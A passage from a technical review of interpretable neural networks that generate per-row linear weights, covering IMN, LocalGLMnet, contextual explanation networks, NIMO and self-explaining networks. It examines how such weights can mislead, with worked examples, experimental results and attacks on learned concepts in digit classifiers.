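| Effect of x_2 | 0.9049 | 0.0090 | 0.7017 |
| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0444 |

The true output for this row, without noise, is 0.604. The multilayer perceptron's intercept and weights add up to 0.590, but almost all of that comes from the intercept, so a reader would conclude that neither feature matters here. The network as a whole must respond to both features, or its test error would be far higher, but it does so by changing the intercept.

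Both features are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the penalty calculation predicts this result. The absolute values of the intercept and weights add up to 0.61, compared with 2.54 for the true values. Hammer and colleagues call this network "unregularized", but it lacked only the penalty they propose. It still had an L1 penalty with λ = 0.01, the smallest of the three values they tried. At that setting, the collapsed solution lowers the loss for this row by about 0.019, more than the 0.010 the noise contributes on average.

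The TabResNet version had the same L1 penalty and did not collapse. Its weights have the right signs and are about three quarters of their true size, even though it predicted less accurately. The penalty thus favors collapse, but whether a network collapses also depends on its architecture and the course of training. The evidence for the L1 explanation is limited, since Hammer and colleagues report one random seed, one test row and no run with λ set to zero. A useful further test would be to check the weights for a row with a feature well above 1, where the calculation predicts a large weight on that feature and an intercept near zero.

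### Contributions depend on the zero point

Even when the weights are right, the contributions depend on where each feature's scale starts. Suppose a model adds 0.1 for each degree of temperature and has an intercept of 5. At 20 °C, temperature contributes 2 and the output is 7. In kelvin, the same temperature is 293.15, so its contribution is 29.3. The intercept becomes −22.3 and the output is still 7. Both versions have the same weight and make the same predictions, but temperature looks far more important in the second.

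Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They made a copy that took pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusted the biases in its first layer to compensate. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, but maps of the gradient multiplied by the pixel value differed. By choosing a different shift for each pixel, Kindermans and colleagues could make a checkered pattern appear in the explanation of a digit.

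They suggest normalising the data, which protects against some shifts but not all. Kadra and colleagues standardise the features in IMN, so each contribution is measured relative to the training average, which depends on who is in the training data. If risk rises by 0.05 for each year of age, a 60-year-old's age contributes 0.5 when the average patient is 50, and −0.25 when the average patient is 65. A feature at its average contributes zero, however large its weight, and so does a missing value that the software has replaced with zero.

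Eisenberg and colleagues subtract the training average when they compute contributions in TICL³, so adding a constant to every value of a feature doesn't change its contributions if the fitted weights stay the same. But the baseline, the score the generated model would give an average row, varies between inputs because the weights do. One customer might have a baseline of 0.3 and contributions totalling 0.2, and another a baseline of 0.6 and contributions totalling −0.1. Both score 0.5, but a reader who saw only the contributions would think that the features favour the first customer and count against the second.

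### Evidence from LocalGLMnet

*LocalGLMnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2021), a paper from insurance mathematics, provides the strongest evidence that training can find sensible weights without special safeguards. Its network generates a coefficient for each feature but uses the same intercept for every row, so the intercept cannot produce the whole prediction by itself. The paper calls this a local generalized linear model because it also allows outcomes such as claim counts, for which the linear sum predicts the logarithm of the average.

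They tested it on 100,000 artificial rows with eight features and the function

½x_1 − ¼x_2² + ½|x_3| sin(2x_3) + ½x_4x_5 + ⅛x_5²x_6

The last two features are irrelevant, though x_8 is correlated with x_2. The network's test error was 1.005, compared with 0.996 for the true function and 1.527 for a linear model. The generated weights on x_1 were close to ½ for all rows, and those on x_7 and x_8 were close to zero. Plots of the contributions clearly showed the quadratic and sine-shaped terms.

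Richman and Wüthrich nevertheless warn that the data do not fully determine the weights. The network could learn a weight of x_k/x_j on feature j, which would make feature j's contribution equal to x_k, the value of a different feature. They saw no sign of this in their tests and suggest that the form of the model makes training unlikely to produce such weights. A likely reason is that x_k/x_j becomes very large when x_j is near zero, which is common once features have a mean of zero.

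Other ambiguities involve only smooth functions, and one of them did appear. The network can represent the term ⅛x_5²x_6 as a weight of ⅛x_5x_6 on x_5, a weight of ⅛x_5² on x_6, or a mixture of both. Richman and Wüthrich explain that the trained network accounted for this term in the weight on x_5. The weight on x_6 did not vary significantly with any feature, so someone looking only at that weight would miss the interaction between x_5 and x_6.

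The weights also differ from the local effects in the terms that LocalGLMnet recovered well. The term −¼x_2² requires a weight of −¼x_2 on x_2, but its derivative is −½x_2, twice as large. Richman and Wüthrich argue that the weights are approximately constant in a small neighbourhood, so the model is nearly linear there. But over a small step, the change in the weights can affect the output as much as the change in the feature, as it does here. IMN could avoid the discrepancy with a weight of −½x_2 and an intercept of ¼x_2², but LocalGLMnet can't because its intercept is constant.

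To decide which features to drop, Richman and Wüthrich add a column of random numbers and measure how far its generated weights are from zero. A feature whose weights stay within a similar range is a candidate for removal. They then retrain without it, because a feature whose own weight is zero may still affect the weights of other features. On French motor insurance data, they removed the area code, vehicle power and two random columns, and the test loss improved slightly, from 23.945 to 23.912.

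Retraining without x_1 would also have exposed the collapse in the experiment by Hammer and colleagues. The weight on x_1 was almost zero in the row they examined, but the best possible prediction without x_1 is 1 + x_2, which raises the mean squared error from about 0.01 to about 2.

### An exact account of the final step

The usual defence of these models is that the linear sum produces the prediction, so anyone with the generated weights can reproduce the output by hand. Richman and Wüthrich say that they make the interpretation part of the model's assumptions, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. Eisenberg and colleagues make a similar case for TICL³, although its contributions add up to a class score, which the method then clips and rescales into a probability.

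This is a real advantage, and in ordinary linear regression it would be enough to show that the weights describe the prediction correctly, because the sum is the whole model, but in a hypernetwork the sum is only the last step. All four solutions in the table for (2, 4) describe that step exactly, including the one that attributes nothing to either feature. An applicant also can't use an exact sum to work out what would happen if their debt were lower, since the network would generate new weights for the changed application.

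The exact explanation of the collapsed network's prediction for the test row is that the intercept contributed 0.593 and the two features together contributed about −0.003. For a row with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1, the correct output is 4. If the network put that prediction in the intercept too, the features' contributions would again be close to zero, and neither explanation would show why one output was nearly seven times the other.

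## Limiting which inputs the weights may depend on

In IMN, every feature has two roles. It helps determine the weights, and the linear model then multiplies it by one of them. The misleading weights 7 and 0 depend on this overlap, because the network has to know x_1 in order to divide by it. One remedy, which the contextual lasso also uses, is to compute the weights from context features c alone and apply them to separate explanatory features x:

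f(c, x) = w_0(c) + w_1(c) x_1 + … + w_p(c) x_p

For a fixed context, this is an ordinary linear model. Changing x_j doesn't change the intercept or the weights, so the extra terms in its local effect disappear and w_j(c) is exactly the local effect. This holds for large changes too. For example, if the context is location and the weight on a home's floor number is −200 at one address, moving up five floors there lowers the predicted price by exactly 1,000. A reader can calculate this without rerunning the network.

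The split also lets the data determine the weights more closely. Rows with the same context must share one intercept and one set of weights, as in ordinary regression, so together they can rule out false weights such as 7 and 0. Contexts such as locations or images rarely repeat exactly, so ruling out false weights usually depends on the network giving similar weights to similar contexts.

### What the split leaves open

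The intercept can still determine the whole prediction if the context is informative enough. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia, with a doctor's note as context and blood results as explanatory features. If the note names the diagnosis, the network can put the answer in the intercept and give every blood result a weight of zero. Those zeros are correct local effects, because the output doesn't respond to the blood results while the note stays the same, but they don't explain the prediction, which came from the note.

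Correlation between context and explanatory features causes a different problem. If c contains copies of x_1 and x_2, the network can divide by the copy of x_1 and output the weights 7 and 0 again. Each weight is still the derivative with respect to x for a fixed c, but in real cases x_1 never changes without its copy in c changing too. Weaker correlation makes the weights uncertain. If the right output is x_1 and c is x_1 plus a little noise, an intercept of c and a weight of 0 predict almost as well as a weight of 1 and no intercept, because the two predictions differ only by the noise.

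### Contextual explanation networks

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) builds a family of models on this split. In the general form, an encoder network turns the context into a probability distribution over linear models, and the prediction is an average over that distribution. The simplest version, deterministic encoding, outputs one linear model per context, just as IMN outputs one per row.

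Al-Shedivat and colleagues see two drawbacks in deterministic encoding. An unrestricted encoder may overfit and produce unstable weights, and a separate linear model for every case doesn't describe the data as a whole. They therefore add a dictionary of K linear models that all contexts share. For each context, the encoder outputs K nonnegative numbers a_k(c) that add up to one, and the generated weights are an average of the dictionary's entries θ_k:

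w(c) = a_1(c) θ_1 + … + a_K(c) θ_K

If two dictionary entries have weights of −1.0 and −0.2 on a reliable water source, and the encoder outputs 0.75 and 0.25, the generated weight is 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.8. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, with an L1 penalty on the entries. An older design, the mixture of experts, averages the predictions of several models instead of their coefficients, so it does not produce a single linear model for each case.

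The size of the dictionary limits how much the weights can vary. With one entry, every case has the same weights, as in ordinary regression. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 512 and found that models predicted much worse when the dictionary was below a critical size, and that large dictionaries made the model as flexible as a deep network.

### Satellite images and household surveys

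Their main example predicts whether clusters of households in Uganda are below the poverty line. The context is a set of satellite images, and the explanatory features are 65 answers from a survey of living standards. A network already trained to predict night-time light from satellite images converts the images into 4,096 numbers, which the encoder uses to combine 16 linear models of the survey answers. There are 500 clusters for training and 142 for testing.

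| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5% | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% | 0.822 |
| Ordinary neural network | Both | 77.4% | 0.787 |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9% | 0.854 |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5% | 0.842 |

The contextual network had the highest accuracy, though the mixture of experts had a higher AUROC. Their accuracies differed by 3.6 percentage points, or about five of the 142 clusters in the test set.

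The encoder tended to choose just one of two dictionary entries. It chose the first more often for urban areas and the second more often for rural ones, and on a map the first was concentrated around the major cities. The two entries give quite different weights to features such as the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. A reader can therefore study two linear models and a map instead of hundreds of separate lists of weights.

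### When the context gives away the answer

A dictionary doesn't stop the encoder from relying on the context alone. With two classes, the encoder can learn one entry that almost always predicts "yes" and another that almost always predicts "no", and choose between them by predicting the answer from the context. Al-Shedivat and colleagues produced this failure with artificial data in which the context separates the classes perfectly. The network learned two linear boundaries but used each only for points of one class, so neither boundary separated the classes.

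Their remedy is a penalty based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The method keeps the weights for one context, applies them to other values of x that could occur in that context, and averages the predicted probabilities. If the average is close to 0 or 1, the weights determine the answer whatever x is, and training penalises them. In the artificial example, the penalty led the network to produce boundaries that separated the classes within each context. The alternative values of x can come from a model of the data or from perturbing the original row. Small perturbations make a poor test because even a sensible model gives nearly the same answer for nearly the same x.

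Al-Shedivat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the explanatory features add to accuracy, compared with using the generated weights alone:

(δ − 1) / log₂ C − ε

δ is a lower limit on the entropy of the answer once the weights are known, C is the number of classes and ε is the error rate. With ten equally likely classes, the bound can reach 0.70 − ε. With two classes, the entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero and gives no assurance.

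Al-Shedivat and colleagues report entropies of about 77% and 72% for the two dictionary entries in the poverty task and take these high values as a reason to trust the explanations. But the task has two classes, so an entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23, and 0.72 bits to a split of 80 to 20. Someone who knew only which entry the encoder had chosen could therefore guess the class correctly more than three quarters of the time, either because the images predict poverty or because one class is more common. The complete model was right 81.5% of the time, so the entropies alone don't show that the survey answers contributed much. Logistic regression did much worse with the images than with the survey, which is better evidence that the survey answers mattered.

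### Film reviews and handwritten digits

In a second experiment, the context is the text of a film review and the model predicts whether the review is positive. The explanatory features are either word counts or the strengths of 200 topics, which a separate program extracts from the text. After training on 25,000 labelled reviews, the topic version had an error rate of 6.24% and the word version 6.52%. The best earlier network trained on the same reviews had an error rate of 7.33%, but language models pretrained on far more text had already reached about 4%.

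The topic weights look sensible. A topic about bad acting and plots has a strongly negative weight for most reviews, and topics about genres have weights near zero. The topic version needed about a tenth as many training reviews to match the ordinary network. This gain was moderate with word counts and absent on handwritten digits, so it depends on how useful the explanatory features are.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimated that, without the entropy penalty, the explanatory features prevented at least 40–60% of the errors that a model using the context alone would make on reviews, but only 10–20% on digits. The digit classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary image network (0.76% error against 0.75%), but most of its accuracy came from the context. In both tasks, the explanatory features come from the same text or image as the context, so changing them while the context stays fixed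 has no clear meaning.

### Weights that change over a patient's future

The same design can predict when a patient will die. Al-Shedivat and colleagues divide the future into weeks or days, and the network generates a separate set of weights for each interval. The linear model for interval t gives a score s_t, and the probability of death in a given interval depends on the scores for that interval and all later ones.

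Suppose three intervals have scores −2, −1 and 1. If we leave out a learned term for transitions between intervals, the total is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 for death in the first interval, −1 + 1 = 0 for death in the second, 1 for death in the third, and 0 for survival. Taking the exponential of each total and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of 3%, 21%, 56% and 21%. A reader can therefore see which features raise the risk in each interval.

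One dataset, SUPPORT2, has 9,105 patients and covers three years in weekly steps. The other, from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge, has 4,000 patients and covers 60 days. The table gives the percentage of correct survival predictions at the times by which 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had died or left the study.

| Model | SUPPORT2: 25% | 50% | 75% | PhysioNet: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
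| Cox regression | 84.1 | 73.7 | 47.6 | 93.0 | 69.6 | 49.1 |
| Linear models with the same weights for every patient | 84.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 85.1 | 65.6 |
| Neural network with unreadable features | 87.7 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| Contextual explanation network | 84.4 | 96.2 | 83.3 | 94.8 | 87.5 | 70.1 |

The contextual network did best in every comparison except the first time point on SUPPORT2. Its largest gain may depend on details of training. *Personalized Survival Prediction with Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) reports 90.8 instead of 96.2 for the same test, with identical figures for the other models.

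On SUPPORT2, the same 50 variables are both the context and the explanatory features, so the weights are not guaranteed to match the local effects. On PhysioNet, the context is 48 hours of measurements, and the explanatory features are the last value of each measurement, which the context already includes.

The weights were still useful for finding a mistake in the data. Charts of the weights over time led Al-Shedivat and colleagues to remove a variable that recorded whether the patient had died in hospital. They kept other variables recorded after admission, such as whether the patient was in a coma at month two. A doctor wouldn't have that information when the patient was admitted, so the accuracy on SUPPORT2 overstates how well the model could do at that point.

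### Comparison with LIME

Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove that LIME, applied to a contextual explanation network, recovers the generated weights if it samples close enough to the input and the weights change smoothly with the context c. The proof assumes c and x can vary independently, so it confirms the basic argument for the split but doesn't cover SUPPORT2, where changing x always changes c.

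They also compared LIME with the contextual network when the explanatory features were poor. They added noise to x, left the context clean, and used LIME to explain an ordinary network that received only the context. LIME's linear models matched that network's predictions almost perfectly even when the features were almost pure noise, because LIME fits a separate linear model for each case and can reproduce an answer from almost any features. The contextual network became less accurate as the noise increased, so a user could tell that the features were poor. Randomly removing features instead of adding noise gave the same results.

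A network that predicts from the context alone would stay accurate however noisy the explanatory features became. High accuracy therefore doesn't in general indicate a meaningful signal in those features, contrary to what Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude. To check for such a signal, a user would also have to compare the model with one that receives only the context.

The contextual network produces explanations much faster than LIME, taking 0.01 milliseconds per explanation on the poverty data compared with LIME's 22 milliseconds. Training took 0.4% longer on that task and 18.6% longer on digits.

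### NIMO

Splitting the inputs requires someone to decide which features are context. In NIMO, Xu and colleagues avoid the decision by using every feature as context for all the others. The model is

f(x) = b_0 + sum over j of b_j (1 + g_j(x_−j)) x_j, with g_j(0) = 0

where x_−j means all the features except x_j. The coefficient b_j is the same for every row, and g_j is a correction for the row in question. If b_j is 0.5 for age and the correction for one patient is 0.4, that patient's weight on age is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. For an average row, where every standardised feature is zero, the corrections vanish and each b_j is the exact local effect. The intercept is constant and cannot absorb the predictions.

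A single network computes all the corrections. For g_j, its input is the row with x_j set to zero, plus the number j in binary, which identifies the missing feature. Subtracting the network's output for an all-zero row ensures that g_j(0) = 0.

Xu and colleagues do not adjust the coefficients and the network side by side. For any given corrections, the model is a linear regression on the rescaled features (1 + g_j) x_j. With a penalty on the squared coefficients, the best coefficients have an exact formula:

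b = (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹ Bᵀy

Each row of B holds the rescaled features of one training example, y holds the correct outputs, λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Xu and colleagues substitute this formula into the loss, so gradient descent adjusts only the network, and the coefficients always suit the network's current corrections. To make some coefficients zero, they use a variant with a separate penalty for each coefficient, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty at the optimum. Another penalty, on the network's first layer, discourages the network from using features that aren't involved in interactions.

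Their toy example uses the tanh-and-sine function given earlier, whose coefficients are 3 and −3, plus a third feature that has no effect. From 200 training rows, NIMO recovered coefficients close to 3, −3 and 0, and its corrections followed the tanh and sine curves. It also gave the third feature almost no weight in the network's first layer.

Xu and colleagues then compared prediction errors on three larger artificial datasets, again with 200 training rows each. Noise alone accounts for a mean squared error of about 0.01.

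| Method | 5 features | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with an L1 penalty | 3.16 | 3.34 | 13.12 |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.11 | 1.48 | 13.72 |
| Neural additive model | 3.43 | 5.13 | 16.54 |
| IMN | 0.14 | 1.19 | 6.31 |
| LassoNet | 0.08 | 2.61 | 1.74 |
| NIMO | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

LassoNet combines a neural network with a linear model and lets the network use only features with a nonzero linear coefficient. NIMO's lead is large, but the functions that generated the data have the same form as NIMO. Xu and colleagues also tuned NIMO's penalties but left IMN at its default settings.

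The differences were smaller on real data. All the methods had similar errors on a diabetes dataset with 442 patients, where the relationships are mostly linear. NIMO clearly beat linear regression on the Boston house prices dataset and did about as well as the other nonlinear methods. It had the lowest error on a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features.

### Dividing up an interaction

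NIMO blocks the division trick because the weight on x_1 cannot depend on x_1, so it can't be (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1. The experiments suggest that this restriction matters, since the coefficients b_j no longer had the right size when Xu and colleagues let each feature influence its own correction.

However, NIMO can still attribute an interaction to either feature. For example, it can represent the function 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, which equals 12 at the input (2, 3), in at least two ways.

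| | Weight on x_1 | Weight on x_2 | Contribution of x_1 | Contribution of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction assigned to x_1 | 1 + x_2 = 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Interaction assigned to x_2 | 1 | 1 + x_1 = 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Local effect | 4 | 3 | | |

Both versions have an intercept of 1, the coefficients b_1 = b_2 = 1 and the same predictions everywhere, but they differ on which feature contributed more. Each gets one local effect right and the other wrong. The penalty on the first layer doesn't favor either version, since the network must use x_2 in one and x_1 in the other.

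Misleading weights are possible even without an interaction. The function x_1 + 3x_2 is equal to

x_1(1 + 1.5x_2) + x_2(3 − 1.5x_1)

because the two added terms cancel. At (2, 4), the weights in this version are 7 and 0, the same as those from the division trick, although neither weight depends on its own feature. The coefficients b_1 = 1 and b_2 = 3 are still correct. Here the first-layer penalty does help, because the network can make the same predictions with no corrections at all.

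NIMO's coefficients are therefore more trustworthy than its weights for individual rows. But they describe only an average case, and a coefficient of zero doesn't mean a feature is irrelevant. In the Boston data, NIMO gave the air-pollution variable a coefficient of zero, which makes its own contribution zero for every home, but the variable could still affect predictions by changing the weights on other features.

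The masking also limits which functions NIMO can learn. A squared term such as x_1² requires a weight on x_1 that depends on x_1, which the masking prevents. On data from x_1² + x_2² + x_3², NIMO's error was 5.34, about the same as linear regression, while LassoNet's was 1.03. After Xu and colleagues added squares and products of the features as extra inputs, NIMO's error fell to 1.01. But this partly undoes the masking, because the network now receives x_1² when it computes the weight on x_1. Changing x_1 also changes x_1², so neither coefficient alone gives the effect of x_1.

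### Choosing the context features

A model whose weights depend on all its inputs has the form x·w(x), which is hard to interpret even when the arithmetic is exact. If the weight on income is 0.8, an extra unit of income may not add 0.8 to the output, because changing income may also change the weight. If only location determines the weights, the weight on floor number describes a comparison between real homes on different floors at the same address.

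With images, the multiplication by x may add very little. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, trained networks to detect triangles by generating a weight for every pixel. The explanations were very similar when they replaced the pixel values with ones, so that the prediction was just the sum of the weights. A version that generated the weights with a simple final layer classified the images accurately, but its weights located the triangles hardly better than chance. A decoder that preserved the layout of the image gave much better weights, so the choice of architecture can help where splitting the inputs isn't practical.

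After this split, the model can't represent interactions between explanatory features, because its weights are fixed for each context. One way to represent 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 is to make x_2 the context and x_1 the only explanatory feature. The intercept and the weight on x_1 are then both 1 + x_2, and the weight is the exact local effect of x_1. No other intercept and weight reproduce the function, provided that x_1 varies within each context. This model doesn't directly give the effect of x_2, but a second model with the roles reversed would.

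The best context features change how the other features matter but don't predict the answer well by themselves. They should also stay the same when an explanatory feature changes. The satellite images only partly meet this condition. If a village replaced its brick walls and roofs, the images might change too, and the encoder could produce different weights. Predicting the effect of rebuilding would then require running the whole model on new images.

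In some applications, the type of data suggests how to split the inputs. Lobet and Chiaromonte propose giving raw images, recordings or genetic sequences to the network and applying the weights to a table of features that experts understand. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), researchers have used networks that generate parameters from context for personalised disease models, treatment effects and drug development. Such a network can produce parameters for a new context without any training data from it, but then there is no data from that context to check them against.

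Even with a good split of the inputs, the weights explain only part of the prediction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that how their encoder uses the context remains uninterpretable. The weights can show how survey answers affect a poverty prediction in one area, but not which roads, roofs or fields in the image led the encoder to produce those weights.

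## Penalties that tie the weights to the model's local behaviour

In many tables, every column matters for both the weights and the prediction, so the inputs can't be sensibly split. Another remedy leaves the network as it is and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the generated weights differ more from how the whole model responds to small changes in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed this kind of penalty in 2018 for models they call self-explaining neural networks (SENN). Researchers still use it. For example, *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies the same loss to a system that learns by trial and error.

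### Self-explaining neural networks

SENN starts from a linear model and loosens it in three ways. A network generates the weights, written θ_i(x). Concepts h_i(x), which may be the raw features or something more abstract, take the place of the features. And a function g combines the products, though it need not be a plain sum:

f(x) = g(θ_1(x)h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x))

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set five conditions:

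- P1: g is monotone and additively separable, so one product can't change the effect of another.
- P2: raising any product θ_i(x)h_i(x) never lowers the output.
- P3: near every input x_0, the weights change by at most L times as much as the concepts, ‖θ(x) − θ(x_0)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x_0)‖. The number L may differ from one x_0 to the next.
- P4: a person can interpret each concept.
- P5: the number of concepts, k, is small.

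Plain addition satisfies P1 and P2, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it in their experiments. If SENN uses plain addition and its concepts are the raw features, it is a per-instance linear model like IMN.

P3 does little to rule out misleading weights, because L can be as large as necessary. When the concepts are raw features, any network whose weights vary smoothly satisfies P3. Even the formula that produces the weights 7 and 0 at the input (2, 4) satisfies it there, with L = 3.4. A stronger constraint has to come from training.

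For images, where single pixels mean little, SENN can learn its concepts. An autoencoder compresses the image into a few numbers h(x) and is trained to reconstruct the image from them, which forces the numbers to keep the important information. A sparsity penalty encourages the network to describe each image with few concepts. Users interpret a concept by looking at the training images for which its value is highest. In one digit classifier, a concept that seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are most common in 7s, counted in favour of "9" for an image of a 9.

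### The gradient penalty

If the weights really were constants, f would be a linear function of the concepts, and each weight would be the derivative of f with respect to its concept. That derivative is hard to compute directly, because the network takes in x and not h(x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore use the chain rule to turn the condition into one about x, and penalise the gap:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

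Here ∇f(x) lists the local effects of the raw inputs, and the Jacobian J_h(x) contains the derivative of each concept with respect to each input. Training minimises the sum of the prediction error, λ times this penalty, and a term for the autoencoder.

With raw features as concepts, J_h drops out and the penalty is the distance between the weights and the local effects. For the example function x_1 + 3x_2, the local effects are 1 and 3. The weights 7 and 0 differ from these by 6 and 3, so the penalty is √(36 + 9), or about 6.7. If the network puts the whole prediction in the intercept and sets both weights to zero, the penalty is √10, or about 3.2. The penalty is zero only when the weights are 1 and 3.

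How much the penalty reduces accuracy depends on whether the model has an intercept, which the published formula leaves out. If the network also generates an intercept for each input, it can represent any smooth function with zero penalty. Without an intercept, the weight for the function x² must be 3 at x = 3 to give the right prediction, although the slope there is 6. If a model has no intercept and zero penalty everywhere, multiplying all the features by a positive number must multiply the output by the same number. Only linear functions are smooth and behave this way, so a strong penalty pulls a model without an intercept towards ordinary linear regression.

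The penalty has a different loophole when the concepts are learned. If θ is the same for every input, the gradient equals θᵀJ_h exactly, so the penalty is zero however complicated h is. But such a model is just an ordinary deep network, whose last layer takes a weighted sum of whatever the earlier layers have computed. With learned concepts, a low penalty therefore shows that the last step is close to linear, but not that anyone can understand the concepts.

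### Stability and accuracy

To test whether similar inputs get similar explanations, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search the neighbourhood of each input for the point x′ that gives the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A lower score means a more stable explanation. SENN scored much lower than LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods on a range of datasets. The search was also more thorough for SENN because it could follow the network's derivatives, while it tried only 40 points for LIME and 200 for the other methods. But LIME and SHAP built each explanation from only 100 samples, far fewer than the 5,000 in LIME's original timing tests. With so few samples, chance alone can make the explanations of two neighbours differ.

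A stable explanation can also be wrong. For the function 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, the correct local effects of x_1 and x_2 are 1 + x_2 and 1 + x_1. These effects change exactly as much as the inputs do, so the correct weights have a stability score of 1. A network that puts the whole function in the intercept and sets both weights to zero has a perfect score of 0.

Increasing the penalty strength λ made SENN's weights more stable. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest. A moderate penalty sometimes raised accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting. On COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants, SENN's accuracy was 82.0% and logistic regression's was 78.5%.

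Four graduate students, among them Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, rebuilt the system from scratch and describe the results in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Their code page lists accuracies of 98.9% on digits and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the originals. But under a strong penalty, accuracy fell considerably more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported, and the students had trouble finding any image whose explanation made sense. They blamed the concepts, which often mixed several properties, such as thickness and roundness. A different autoencoder, designed to separate these properties, helped somewhat, but the concepts still overlapped.

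Some later work encourages stable weights without comparing them with the gradient. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, study which of several time series help predict the others. Their network generates a matrix of weights for each past time step, and the loss includes the squared difference between the matrices at consecutive moments. The model is an ordinary linear one if the matrices never change from one moment to the next, but otherwise the weights need not equal the local effects. With the function x² and no intercept, moving from x = 3 to 3.1 changes the weight by only 0.1, which adds little to the loss, even though the weight is always half the true local effect. The weight does have the right sign, which is most of what this application needs. On simulated data, their method found the links between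 series about as well as other neural methods and was better at telling positive influences from negative ones.

### Attacks on the concepts

The gradient penalty restricts how the weights change relative to the concepts, but it places no limit on how fast the concepts change when the input does. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, took advantage of this. They trained SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, using code from Alvarez-Melis. They then altered an image of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a particular 2, while the network went on classifying it as a 9. The search minimised

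‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λ × (classification loss for the original digit)

where x* is the altered image and x_t is the target. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is a generous allowance, although Zheng and colleagues describe the two images as visually close.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack over the whole test set, with 100 randomly chosen images as possible targets. After the attack, an image's concepts were typically closer to those of an image of a different digit than an unaltered image's concepts are to those of the nearest example of its own digit. They chart these distances but don't give a success rate.

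The weights θ(x) hardly changed during the attack. The stability score divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so it would rate these altered explanations as extremely stable. The altered 9 had roughly the concepts of a 2 and the weights of a 9, and the network classified it as a 9. This suggests that the weights alone determined much of the answer, as a doctor's note can when it serves as the context. Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to follow the concepts, and do not explain the result.

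PrototypeDL, an older network, is an even clearer case. Its concepts are an image's distances from 15 learned prototype digits, and its weights are constant, so its stability score is zero. In one attack, Zheng and colleagues altered an image of a 2 that was 0.23 away from a prototype 2. Afterwards, the nearest prototype was a 0, 0.94 away, and the nearest prototype 2 was 1.12 away. The network still classified the image as a 2, so its explanation for that label was the image's resemblance to a 0.

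Zheng and colleagues suggest training on attacked images, or penalising concepts that change too quickly. The closest test of the first suggestion seems to be *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022), which tried it on concept bottleneck models. These models learn their concepts from human labels, such as the wing colour of a bird. The attack was meant to make a concept disappear without changing the predicted class or, for X-rays, to shift the concept's value by a large amount.

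| Share of concepts successfully attacked | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes trained together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Trained on attacked images, concepts first | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The defence helps a great deal, but SENN can't use it unchanged. The defence trains the network to give the correct concept labels for attacked images, and SENN's learned concepts have no labels. A version for SENN would have to use the concepts SENN computes for the unaltered image as the target.

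None of this affects a table with named columns, where the features themselves are the concepts. An attacker can't make a debt of 5,000 look like a debt of 500 without changing the debt. The weights could still be vulnerable, which is one reason to examine how they behave over a region instead of at a single point.

### Checking nearby points

A derivative measures how a function changes over an infinitely small step. If a function has small ripples on a steady rise, its derivative may be positive at one point and negative at a nearby one, and neither value is a good guide to the overall trend. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, 2019) therefore penalise errors over a neighbourhood whose width the user chooses.

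Their method, ExpO, applies to any neural network and doesn't generate weights. For each training row, it samples points around the row, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. The penalty is the average squared error of that fit. A network trained this way is easier to explain with LIME afterwards. Fitting the linear model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features and needs at least as many samples as features, so Plumb and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation because it varies only one randomly chosen feature at a time.

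On seven regression datasets, the full version reduced the errors of LIME's explanations by about a quarter or more, and often by more than half, with little effect on accuracy. On the wine quality dataset, for example, the explanation error fell from 0.033 to 0.0025 and the prediction error from 0.65 to 0.64. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the network's parameters had almost no effect on the explanations.

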